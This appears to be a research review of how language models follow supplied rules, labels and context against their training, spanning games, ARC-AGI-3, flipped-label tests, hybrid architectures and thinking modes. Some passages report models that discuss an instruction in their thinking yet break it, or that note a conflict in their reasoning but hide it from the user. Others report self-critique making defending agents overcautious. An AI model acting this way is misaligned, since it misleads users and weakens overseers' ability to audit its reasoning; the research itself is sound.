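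| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 41 → 32.05 (29 to 33) | 18.8 → 20.05 (19.5 to 20.25) | 1 → 0.9 (0 to 2) | 0.4 → 1 (0.4 to 1) |
| Llama3.3-70B | 41.7 → 40 (34 to 48) | 22.2 → 30 (27 to 37) | 2 → 1 (1 to 2) | 0.1 → −1 (−1 to 1) |

On Bandit, the simplest game, the guidance lowered the three smaller models' scores by about six to nine points. The models' own advice was repeatedly to try both machines, even when one was clearly better. The small models made their largest gains on the harder games, while the 70-billion-parameter model got worse at both Hanoi and Messenger. In Messenger, its planner avoided the enemy so cautiously that it ran out of moves. But the same model gained nearly eight points at Rock Paper Scissors. Guidance could also make up for a model's smaller size. With Reflection and the Oracle, Llama3-8B reached a median of 26 at Rock Paper Scissors, above the largest model's unaided 22.2,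 though its three runs ranged from 12 to 36.

Wong and colleagues stress this instability, but their figures may exaggerate it. They describe every score as an average over many episodes, yet all 48 scores they report for the Oracle are whole numbers, which averages rarely are. If those scores come from single episodes, they would vary more than averages would under any strategy.

The gains on hard games look even less reliable in their follow-up, which tested Mistral-Nemo-12B over five runs. The model reached the goal in Messenger 7.8% of the time with the Planner and 7.0% without it. In Hanoi it placed 0.4 disks with the Planner, 0.7 with the Oracle and 0.2 alone, while a player moving at random placed 0.9. Because the model still did worse than random play in Hanoi, its gains there are weak evidence that the guidance improved its judgement.

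The study doesn't isolate size either. The four models come from three developers, and DeepSeek-R1-14B is a reasoning model. The two Llama models are the closest match, but they belong to different releases.

In a later study, *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) asked five models to write missing logic rules for a program that answers questions about pictures. The models had no decision rules to obey, but they were given a prescribed way of working, with step-by-step reasoning, several alternative answers and rounds of correction. Based on how the models responded to this elaborate prompting, the study calls Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B "overburdened", GPT-4o and DeepSeek "balanced", and Gemini 3 "saturated", meaning too capable to need all of this guidance.

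This pattern differs from Khan's Prompting Inversion, in which the weaker models benefited from added rules. The labels also fit the data poorly. Eiter and colleagues removed the three kinds of help one at a time on three sets of pictures. This gave 18 comparisons for the two "overburdened" models, and accuracy fell in 13 of them. Llama 3 70B improved from 94.1% to 98.9% on one set without the corrections, but dropped from 88.5% to 83.0% on another without step-by-step reasoning.

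### Memory in the ARC-AGI-3 setups

Frontier models can still gain a great deal from a change of scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

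The adapted setup contained no advice about how to play. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two setups by what the model retains. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

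Strategic advice would be quite different. ARC Prize publishes, for education only, a sample agent called GuidedLLM whose prompt includes the rules and strategy of a particular game. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made the same distinction when he responded to OpenAI's result. The Decoder reported that he ruled out setups that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings available to every customer.

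Memory also changed how much reasoning effort seemed to matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the previous Astra model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, they ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, with 35.2% for no reasoning. With the adapted setup, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Much of what the model lacked on the standard setup was access to its earlier reasoning, but an experimenter using only that setup would have concluded that it had a lot of room to improve and depended heavily on long deliberation.

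## Supplied labels that contradict what a model has learned

Deference is easier to see when a supplied rule contradicts what the model has learned, because following the rule then means changing the answer. The simplest experiment of this kind is the flipped-label test, in which the prompt contains examples with their labels swapped:

| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast | negative |
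| Two hours of my life I will never get back | positive |
| Beautifully shot and very moving | negative |
| The jokes fall flat and the plot makes no sense | positive |
| I laughed from start to finish | ? |

The model has to supply the last label, which is "positive" by the ordinary meaning of the words but "negative" by the pattern of the examples. Researchers usually score answers by ordinary meaning, so a low score means the model is following the examples. A model that guesses between the two labels scores about 50%, and one that identifies the sentiment of every review and swaps every label scores 0%.

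The supplied rule in this test is unusual because, unlike a written spending cap, it is never stated, so the model has to infer it. A model that answers "positive" may have worked out that the labels were swapped and disregarded the swap, or may never have worked it out.

### Size and instruction training in 2023

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, 2023) ran the test on five families of models, all now long out of date. Three came from OpenAI: GPT-3 (about 350 million to 175 billion parameters), InstructGPT and Codex (sizes not public for either). The other two were Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, each in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The six tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognising duplicate questions. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and each task had 100 test items.

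Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answer even when every example contradicted it. The model that followed flipped labels most often, an InstructGPT model called text-davinci-002, matched the correct labels 90.3% of the time with correct examples and 22.5% with flipped ones. If it always gave one of the two labels, it followed the flipped labels 77.5% of the time. If its answers with correct examples are taken as its own judgement, it followed the flipped label in 75% to 86% of the cases where the two conflicted, depending on which items it got wrong with correct examples.

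Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override learned meanings emerges with scale. Their best evidence comes from the PaLM models, which share training data and procedure and differ only in size. GPT-3 fits this conclusion less well. The performance of its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, fell to the level of guessing but no lower, and the researchers classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. That definition makes the claim that large models can follow flipped labels partly circular.

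They also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Each pair of models has the same network and size, so the comparison isolates the effect of that training. With all labels flipped, PaLM scored as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored clearly below 50%. Instruction training had made the models less likely to depart from the usual meaning of a label. It also made the 8-billion-parameter model better at learning a new rule from examples when the rule didn't contradict an old one. With the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM at that size scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM.

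This doesn't hold for all instruction training, since text-davinci-002 had also been through a version of it. Flan-PaLM's training used labels in their natural sense, which would strengthen the habit that a model has to override in the test.

### Small models and more examples

Later work found the same resistance in other small models but weakened the case for a size threshold. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually learned flipped labels significantly less well than ordinary ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that they overrode the learned meaning in 0% of cases.

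The zero override rate is an artefact, because Krishna Kumar counted an override only when an answer matched both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. The share of answers that matched only the flipped label is more useful. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was 52.6% and 51.6% on two sets of reviews, although the model had scored above 90% without examples. Eight flipped examples had reduced a good classifier to roughly the level of guessing. The prompt also still included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, so a model that gave the true label was following the only written rule.

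More examples might have completed the reversal. One flipped example lowered the model's sentiment score by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, while the 2023 experiment used 32. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 40 worked solutions to a yes-or-no puzzle about flipping coins, with sound reasoning but the opposite final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model began to reverse its answers systematically, contrary to the earlier claim about size. But a puzzle about coins may be easier to reverse than the meaning of "positive". In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned to flip labels for financial sentiment, but needed substantially more examples than to adopt a persona.

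Small models can follow supplied labels too readily. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the label "cat", then a description of a dog. None scored above 12%. The largest, Qwen3-8B, scored 86% with a balanced mixture of labels, 42% when seven of the eight were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the tested models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. The models were probably copying from the available labels rather than applying a rule, and a score for adherence alone would not distinguish the two.

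Training a model on reversed labels can also help it follow them. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a navigation task. Giving the model examples in the prompt worked very poorly, and further training worked significantly better.

### Prompts that contradict stored knowledge

In related experiments, the prompt contains a false statement and a question whose answer the model learned in training. The statement is a supplied fact rather than a rule, but these experiments test the same conflict between prompt and training, and they cover much newer models.

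Scale has the opposite effect on single false claims in at least some models. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied the Cerebras-GPT family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the model's internal score for the wrong answer. The rise was 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. But the boost from an irrelevant word, such as "Calculator", grew from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia family showed both trends. So larger models in these families were less swayed by a single false claim but more inclined to copy an arbitrary word. Neither measure tests whether a model follows a consistent pattern across many examples, as the largest models did in the flipped-label test.

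Frontier models still accept many false claims. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Unfamiliarity with the facts can't explain this, because four of the five models tested repeated the false answer at least 94% of the time on questions about the most famous third of the subjects. When the models first gave their own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

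An explicit rule about which source to trust made a larger difference. The models almost always followed the document when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the situation matters more than which model is answering. That holds when models are given only the false sentence, but they differed by up to 65 percentage points when told to use their own knowledge. The models differ in too many ways for the experiment to explain this gap.

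Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that GPT-5.2 had trouble following a rule about which source to use, whether the rule specified its own knowledge or a supplied passage. Told to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When the rule was to rely only on the passage, an implausible contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points because it still drew on its own knowledge. Stronger wording changed the scores but not this pattern. GPT-5.2 relied on its prompt too much under the first rule and too little under the second, which a single figure for its reliance would hide.

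*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions that each had already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. It then gave them a well-written document supporting a wrong answer. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own more often than the rest. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their thinking than in the explanation they gave the user. A final answer can therefore look like simple deference even when the model noted the conflict in its thinking.

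### Training that strengthens or weakens deference

Several comparisons support the 2023 finding that instruction training can make a model rely less on its prompt. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training on the same 100 arithmetic problems, with prompts that stated a wrong answer. The model gave that answer 90% of the time before the training and 59% after. Since both versions have the same architecture and initial training, the 31-point difference comes from the later training.

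The cause may be the contents of the training data. According to *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), few examples in three common instruction datasets require the model to use information from the user's text, so models may learn to give that text less weight. Training can also have the opposite effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with varying amounts of relevant context. More context in training made the models more accurate when the prompt contained supporting information, and generally less accurate when it contained misleading information or none. This pattern held across four model sizes and in health, economics, law and psychology.

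Training for long reasoning has no consistent effect. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against habits from training, such as writing code without comments or giving deliberately wrong answers. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% on the English questions, and the non-thinking version scored 40.3%. On deliberately wrong answers, the category closest to flipped labels, the thinking version scored 58.4% and the non-thinking version 21.9%. But on the Question Correction category, the thinking version scored 5.9% and the non-thinking version 34.8%. The two versions had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

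Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found signs of the opposite effect. They altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked, for example by making the rabbits in the Fibonacci puzzle permanently infertile. Some reasoning models treated the new condition as a mistake and solved the familiar problem. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49.2% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.1%, counting only attempts in which the model had registered the new condition. QwQ-32B also scored lower on 50 other problems, but the error ranges overlap on both sets.

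### How a network carries a rule forward

The comparisons above either don't consider the network's design or vary it along with other things. But the design determines how a rule at the top of a prompt can affect a much later decision.

A transformer uses attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. For every token, each attention layer adds a key, which is a list of numbers used for matching, and a value, which holds content, to a store called the key-value cache. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query and multiplies it with each stored key to get a matching score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. If the prompt begins with a $5,000 spending cap, the query in week 50 can match the key for "5,000" directly. Fifty weeks of sales figures have not altered that key or its value, but they have added thousands of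 other keys, which can reduce the weight the cap receives.

A state-space model keeps a fixed-size state *h* instead of such a store. It updates *h* with each token *x*, roughly as *h*(new) = *A* × *h*(old) + *B* × *x*, then computes its output from *h*. In Mamba, the best-known design of this type, *A* and *B* depend on the current token, so the network can preserve some information and let the rest fade. The spending cap still affects the order in week 50 only if every update since the first line has preserved it.

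A state-space model's fixed-size state must eventually lose information as the input grows. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so 1,000 random tokens carry about 15,600 bits, more than a 10,000-bit state can hold. But a spending cap written in 15 tokens needs at most about 234 bits, which even a small state has room for. If the model loses the cap, it's probably because training didn't teach it to keep that information.

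### Transformers and state-space models compared

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state is limited in how much it can copy. In their experiments on synthetic copying tasks, transformers also learned more efficiently and generalized better to cases outside their training. Pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text from a prompt.

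Copying is the hardest case for a fixed-size state because the model must retain the whole string. Inferring a rule from examples is easier, since the model can keep the rule and discard the examples. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch on such tasks, including working out a linear formula from sample points. Mamba did as well as a transformer on a range of them, including when both used the same amount of computation. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba also closely matched transformers on simple functions and language tasks.

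These comparisons come closest to isolating network architecture, and they measure whether a network can retain and apply what its prompt contains. An agent needs that ability to obey a spending cap, but a transformer that can quote the cap perfectly might still exceed it by ordering $12,000 worth of stock. A network trained only to copy strings or fit formulas hasn't learned a competing answer, so its score doesn't show whether it would follow the prompt or its training when the two conflict.

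Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, introduced a conflict by giving flipped labels to transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two, all with roughly 1 billion parameters. Every model improved at the flipped task as it was given examples, and models with attention improved most. It is hard to conclude from these gains that the models followed the flipped labels, because a model that can do the original task starts with a very low score when the marking is flipped and can gain a great deal just by guessing. The study also used existing models from different developers, trained on different data, which could explain the differences between them.

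### Recalling and obeying in hybrid models

Many recent open models are hybrids that contain both attention and a recurrent state like that of a state-space model. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared the two mechanisms inside a single trained network. They let a model read some text, erased either the key-value cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. In one task, the text was a small dictionary and the model had to look up an entry. In another, the text was an instruction such as "Answer only in French" and the question was in English.

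| Model | Task | Both kept | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Look up an entry | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Answer in the set language | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | Look up an entry | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | Answer in the set language | 97% | 1% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Look up an entry | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Answer in the set language | 96% | 25% | 41% |

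In most of the nine models, the recurrent state mattered most for obeying an instruction, even though attention gives access to the exact words. With only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the required language in 90% of cases but answered in it only 5% of the time.

Some of the failures could be due to the damage done by erasing half of a model's memory, so the researchers also combined the cache from one prompt with the state from another, which kept both parts intact. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers took the dictionary entry from the prompt that supplied the cache and the language from the prompt that supplied the state. The division was weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, at about 72%.

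The experiment holds training and size constant, so it is unusually good evidence about mechanism. Ordinary transformers follow such instructions with no recurrent state, so the result doesn't imply that attention can't carry an instruction. These hybrids had learned a particular way to divide the work between attention and recurrent state. The instruction concerned only the language of the reply, whereas obeying a spending cap during a shortage would require the model to recall an exact number and forgo an order that its own forecast supports.

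## Thinking switched on and off, with and without hints

Switching thinking on and off in one model isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because the weights (the parameter values set in training) stay the same. If a purchasing agent stays within its spending cap with thinking on but exceeds it with thinking off, the difference can't be due to its training or network architecture.

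Turning thinking on still changes more than one thing. Each token that a model generates takes another pass through the network, so a model that thinks for 2,000 tokens before ordering does far more computation than one that answers at once. It can also write down intermediate results and read them back. If thinking helps, the reason could be the extra computation or the written results. The extra text can also hurt, by putting more text between the spending cap and the decision or by using up the length limit before the model answers.

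Switching thinking on and off does not by itself show whether thinking changes how much a model needs a rule. Researchers would have to measure how much the rule helps in both modes, but most experiments have varied thinking and outside help separately.

### Matrix puzzles

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested models on Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning in people, with thinking on and off and with and without hints. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing, and the solver has to work out the patterns in the rows and columns. The image version uses shapes. In the text version, each cell contains a string of characters, and the strings might grow by two characters at each step or always contain an even number of vowels. Models chose from eight options, except in a second text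 version, where they wrote the missing string themselves.

| Puzzle version | Thinking off (4 models) | Hints added (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, eight options | Better (p = 0.021) | No significant change (p = 0.177) |
| Text, free answer | Mixed (p = 0.83) | No significant change (p = 0.45) |
| Images, eight options | Mixed (p = 0.173) | No significant change (p = 0.666) |

Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the seven wrong options confuse a model that thinks at length. However, the evidence that switching thinking off helps is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate. It comes from one of three comparisons, using four models that each took the test once. The simplest correction for making three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which this result would not meet.

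The researchers also changed the prompt, telling the models to explain their thought process when thinking was on and to give only the final answer when it was off. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking can't be turned off, so they told it not to reason. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast had thought for so long on these puzzles that they ran out of room to finish their answers and scored worse, so the researchers turned off their thinking for the main results. If the comparison included runs like those, part of the gain came from finishing the answer.

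The hints told models which patterns to consider. Most scores barely moved and a few fell. Haznitrama and colleagues reason that a hint helps only a model that can act on it, so the models' difficulty must be with the abstract reasoning itself, not with knowing what to look for. This is plausible, and it would explain why having room to improve wasn't enough. GPT-5, for example, solved 54% of the multiple-choice text puzzles, so it had 46 points to gain.

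But the explanation is inferred from the lack of an effect. Hints would also have no overall effect if they named patterns the models were already checking, or if they helped on some puzzles and misled on others. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to give the same hints to the same models with thinking on and off. A model that has to think to use a hint should benefit only when thinking is on.

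Another form of help in the same paper shows a clearer pattern. In a search game, the model looks for tokens hidden in 12 numbered boxes. A perfect score is 1, and the model loses marks for opening boxes it should know are empty. It can always see its earlier moves. The researchers added automatic notes that restated the position on every turn.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
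| GLM 4.5V | 0.536 | 0.851 | +0.315 |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.574 | 0.803 | +0.229 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.760 | 0.782 | +0.022 |
| o4-mini | 0.811 | 0.935 | +0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.826 | −0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.965 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 | 0.973 | −0.010 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.994 | 0.964 | −0.030 |

The average gain was not significant (p = 0.161), but the four lowest-scoring models all gained and the four highest all lost slightly, as the headroom hypothesis predicts. However, each score is an average of only three runs, and a model that scored badly through bad luck would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. The notes contained facts about the game but no advice on how to play it.

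### A hidden map of words

Hints helped more when they supplied something the model clearly lacked. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to positions on a line or grid. The model never saw this map. It read a long list of words in which neighbours on the map appeared next to each other, then a few examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. It then had to apply the rule to a new word.

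Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very badly on the grids without help. They improved but still made mistakes when the prompt gave the dimensions of the grid and explained that the examples linked one position to another. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, they answered almost perfectly. They could therefore work out the rule from the examples and apply it, but they couldn't reliably work out where the words were on the grid. The matrix experiment had no comparable condition to show where the models' difficulty lay.

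Limiting thinking had less consistent effects. Flash can run without thinking, which sometimes improved its results greatly, especially when it only had to predict the next word in a list built from a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on what its network had absorbed from the list instead of on faulty written reasoning. Pro often did worse with less thinking, but its minimum is 128 thinking tokens, so the two models didn't receive the same treatment. The researchers tested hints and limits on thinking separately here too, so it's unclear whether Flash would need the hints more or less when it doesn't think.

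### Which instructions thinking helps a model follow

Both puzzle experiments measured whether models got the right answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) measured how well models followed written instructions. It tested five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly 100 words. Each model had the same weights and task prompts with thinking on and off, and the program checked only the final answer.

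Thinking reduced the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. The drop shrank from the smallest model up to the one with 14 billion parameters, then grew again at 32 billion. Between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, so results changed on more prompts than the small net drop suggests.

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 kinds of instruction into three groups. The five "planning" kinds require a model to count, coordinate parts of its answer or keep track of a property of the whole text. The nine "precision" kinds depend on exact local form, so one stray character can make an answer fail. The other 11 showed no stable effect. The table shows the percentage-point change in pass rate when thinking was on.

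| Kind of instruction | Qwen3, all answers | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Range across four Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | −8.5 | −1.8 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Other | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 results are partly circular, because Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing which instructions thinking had helped or harmed in those models. Tencent's Hunyuan models provide better evidence because the grouping did not depend on their results. With thinking on, all four followed planning instructions better and precision instructions worse, although their overall scores stayed the same or rose. One of the four is a mixture-of-experts model and the other three are dense. Its results fall within the range of the other three, so this difference in architecture had no visible effect on the pattern.

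Some of the loss in precision came from longer answers, which offer more chances for mistakes. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the loss fell from 8.5 points to 1.8. This comparison leaves out 57% of the pairs, including those where thinking changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss was due to length.

A model can also discuss a rule at length and then break it. Senthil Kumar used a small search-ranking model to score how closely each stretch of thinking related to the instruction. For planning instructions, this score barely correlated with whether the answer complied (about 0.02). It was highest, on average, when the model failed with thinking on and passed with it off. The score is crude, but the result suggests that an agent may break a spending cap even if its thinking mentions it, so checking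 for the mention is not a reliable audit.

IFEval's instructions govern the form of an answer, whereas a spending cap limits a decision that the model may have reasons to make differently. A weekly cap does resemble the planning instructions in that the model has to keep a running total of its orders. Thinking might therefore help a model stay within the cap, unless it also leads the model to a reason for exceeding it.

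### Reasoning effort in unfamiliar card games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, tested reasoning effort on decisions with something at stake. A program generated two-player card games that combine betting with features such as auctions and simultaneous moves, so models couldn't rely on having seen the same games in training. The prompt contained each game's rulebook and told the model to maximise the chips it could expect to win. (Poker agents, by contrast, sometimes receive betting rules that tell them how to play.)

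The researchers paired each low-effort match with a high-effort match against the same opponent, using the same shuffled deck. Across 620 pairs, more effort raised the average margin in all four model families. The increase ranged from 0.21 chips a game for GPT-5 to 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.24 to 0.60) and, marginally, for GPT-5 (0.02 to 0.41). The intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wide enough to be compatible with a substantial benefit or none.

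These figures don't show which family benefits most from thinking, because "low effort" meant different things for different models. Claude and GPT-5 have a budget of reasoning tokens, while Shadarevian and colleagues describe the Gemini setting as either on or off.

In a study of 22 models, Jia and colleagues found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better choices in strategic games. This need not conflict with the gains from effort, because their ranking compares different models. A weak model may write a long chain because the game is hard for it, while a strong one reaches a good move quickly. Longer reasoning could then be correlated with worse play across models, even if every model would play better by thinking more.

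Differences between models can also be much larger than the effect of thinking. In the main *GENSTRAT* tournament, the first of nine models finished 3.2 chips a game ahead of the last and 1.2 ahead of the second-last. Extra effort within a single model added about half a chip at most. A ranking of models is therefore poor evidence of how much of the best player's advantage comes from thinking.

### Context, self-critique and delegation in network defence

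Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026), in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, varied what an agent saw, how it deliberated and whether it delegated. The agent defended a simulated network of 13 computers against a scripted attacker for 30 turns. It could not directly see which computers the attacker controlled. Each turn, it could monitor the network, analyse a computer, try to remove malicious software, set up a decoy, or restore a computer to a clean state. It lost points for compromised computers and incurred a high penalty for restoring them. Six models from five families played 3,475 games in all.

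The researchers supplied context in different combinations of three components. The raw observation was a long list of each computer's processes and connections. Ordinary software compiled the status summary, which listed only the computers that had changed and what the agent had already done to each. The log recorded earlier actions and the agent's reasons for them. Every prompt also briefly described the agent's role and the available actions, but none explained how the attacker worked, which computers mattered most or when to restore one. Gains from this context therefore reflect better information, not supplied rules.

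The table shows the average points lost per game, so lower is better. A defender that did nothing lost 218.7 points, and a simple heuristic lost 58.8.

| Model | Raw observation | Raw observation and summary | Summary and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 98.4 | 47.0 | 112.9 |
| Llama | 214.7 | 51.4 | 57.1 |
| Devstral | 155.1 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen | 218.2 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 214.7 | 200.0 | 208.7 |
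| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8 | 113.7 | 52.0 |

Adding the summary to the raw observation significantly reduced losses for every model except Gemini 3 Flash, whose change was within the margin of error. Llama and Qwen had done about as badly as a defender that took no action, but with the summary they roughly matched the simple heuristic.

In the deliberation experiment, the researchers gave the agent tools for questioning, criticising and revising its plan before it acted, rather than switching built-in thinking on or off. At the highest level, they also gave it a written procedure: review the situation, pick the most critical target, gather information, get suggestions and choose one action. This procedure is a supplied rule, so comparing self-critique with and without it isolates its effect. In the delegation conditions, a planner could consult an analyst, which assessed one computer, and an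 adviser, which ranked possible actions. All the conditions below used the summary and log.

| Model | Neither | Self-critique | Self-critique and procedure | Delegation | Delegation and self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 112.9 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 24.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama | 57.1 | 75.0 | 100.8 | 69.5 | 108.0 |
| Devstral | 79.3 | 80.6 | 40.9 | 37.8 | 127.4 |
| Qwen | 61.5 | 92.4 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 30.1 |
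| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 208.7 | 168.9 | 157.0 | 183.1 | 186.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.1 | 23.6 |

Self-critique alone reduced losses only for Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the two models doing worst without it. Adding the procedure then reduced losses for five of the six models. The improvement was clear for Devstral, Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash, whose confidence intervals before and after don't overlap. Llama lost more points with the procedure, but its intervals overlap. The procedure's effect is a little hard to interpret because its published text refers to the analyst and adviser, which an agent working alone did not have.

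The procedure's benefit depended on more than how much room a model had to improve. Flash-Lite had by far the most room, yet it improved by only 12 points, compared with 34 for Gemini 3 Flash. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that Flash-Lite could not handle the structured inputs and outputs the system required. If so, this result is a better example than the matrix puzzle results of a model that couldn't act on the help it received.

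Delegation and self-critique are the only two factors that the researchers came close to testing in every combination. Self-critique cut Grok's losses by about 60 points when Grok worked alone, but raised them by 16 points when all three agents in the team used it. Bogdanov and colleagues report that adding self-critique to the team made all six models worse, although the changes for Qwen and Flash-Lite are too small to distinguish from chance.

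One pair of Devstral games shows how the harm could arise. Without self-critique, the team restored computers 12 times and lost 13.3 points. With self-critique, it set up 13 decoys, restored one computer and lost 211.2 points. Each agent's self-critique had led it to wait for better evidence, so the advice the planner received was already too cautious.

The experiment didn't include self-critique with the raw observation alone, so it can't show whether deliberation makes up for poor information or reduces a model's need for the summary. It also used mid-range models, and the researchers caution that frontier models may respond differently.

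## Poker agents given the correct betting rule

An agent may break a rule because it disagrees with the rule or because it cannot work out what the rule requires. Poker helps separate these explanations because software can calculate what a betting rule prescribes for any hand. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em against one another and gave some of them a standard rule about when to stay in a hand.

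### Equity and pot odds

When an opponent bets, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more). Suppose the pot holds 80 chips, including the opponent's bet, and calling costs 20. The player's equity, *p*, is the chance of winning the hand. Calling wins 80 chips with probability *p* and loses 20 otherwise, so the average gain is 80*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 20. Folding wins or loses no more chips, so calling is better than folding whenever *p* is above 20/100, or 20%.

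That threshold is the pot odds, the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. On average, a call loses 5 chips with 15% equity and gains 22 chips with 42% equity.

The rule is correct only for choosing between calling and folding when no more betting follows. Whether to raise depends on how the opponents would respond, which neither number measures.

### Adherence with and without the rule

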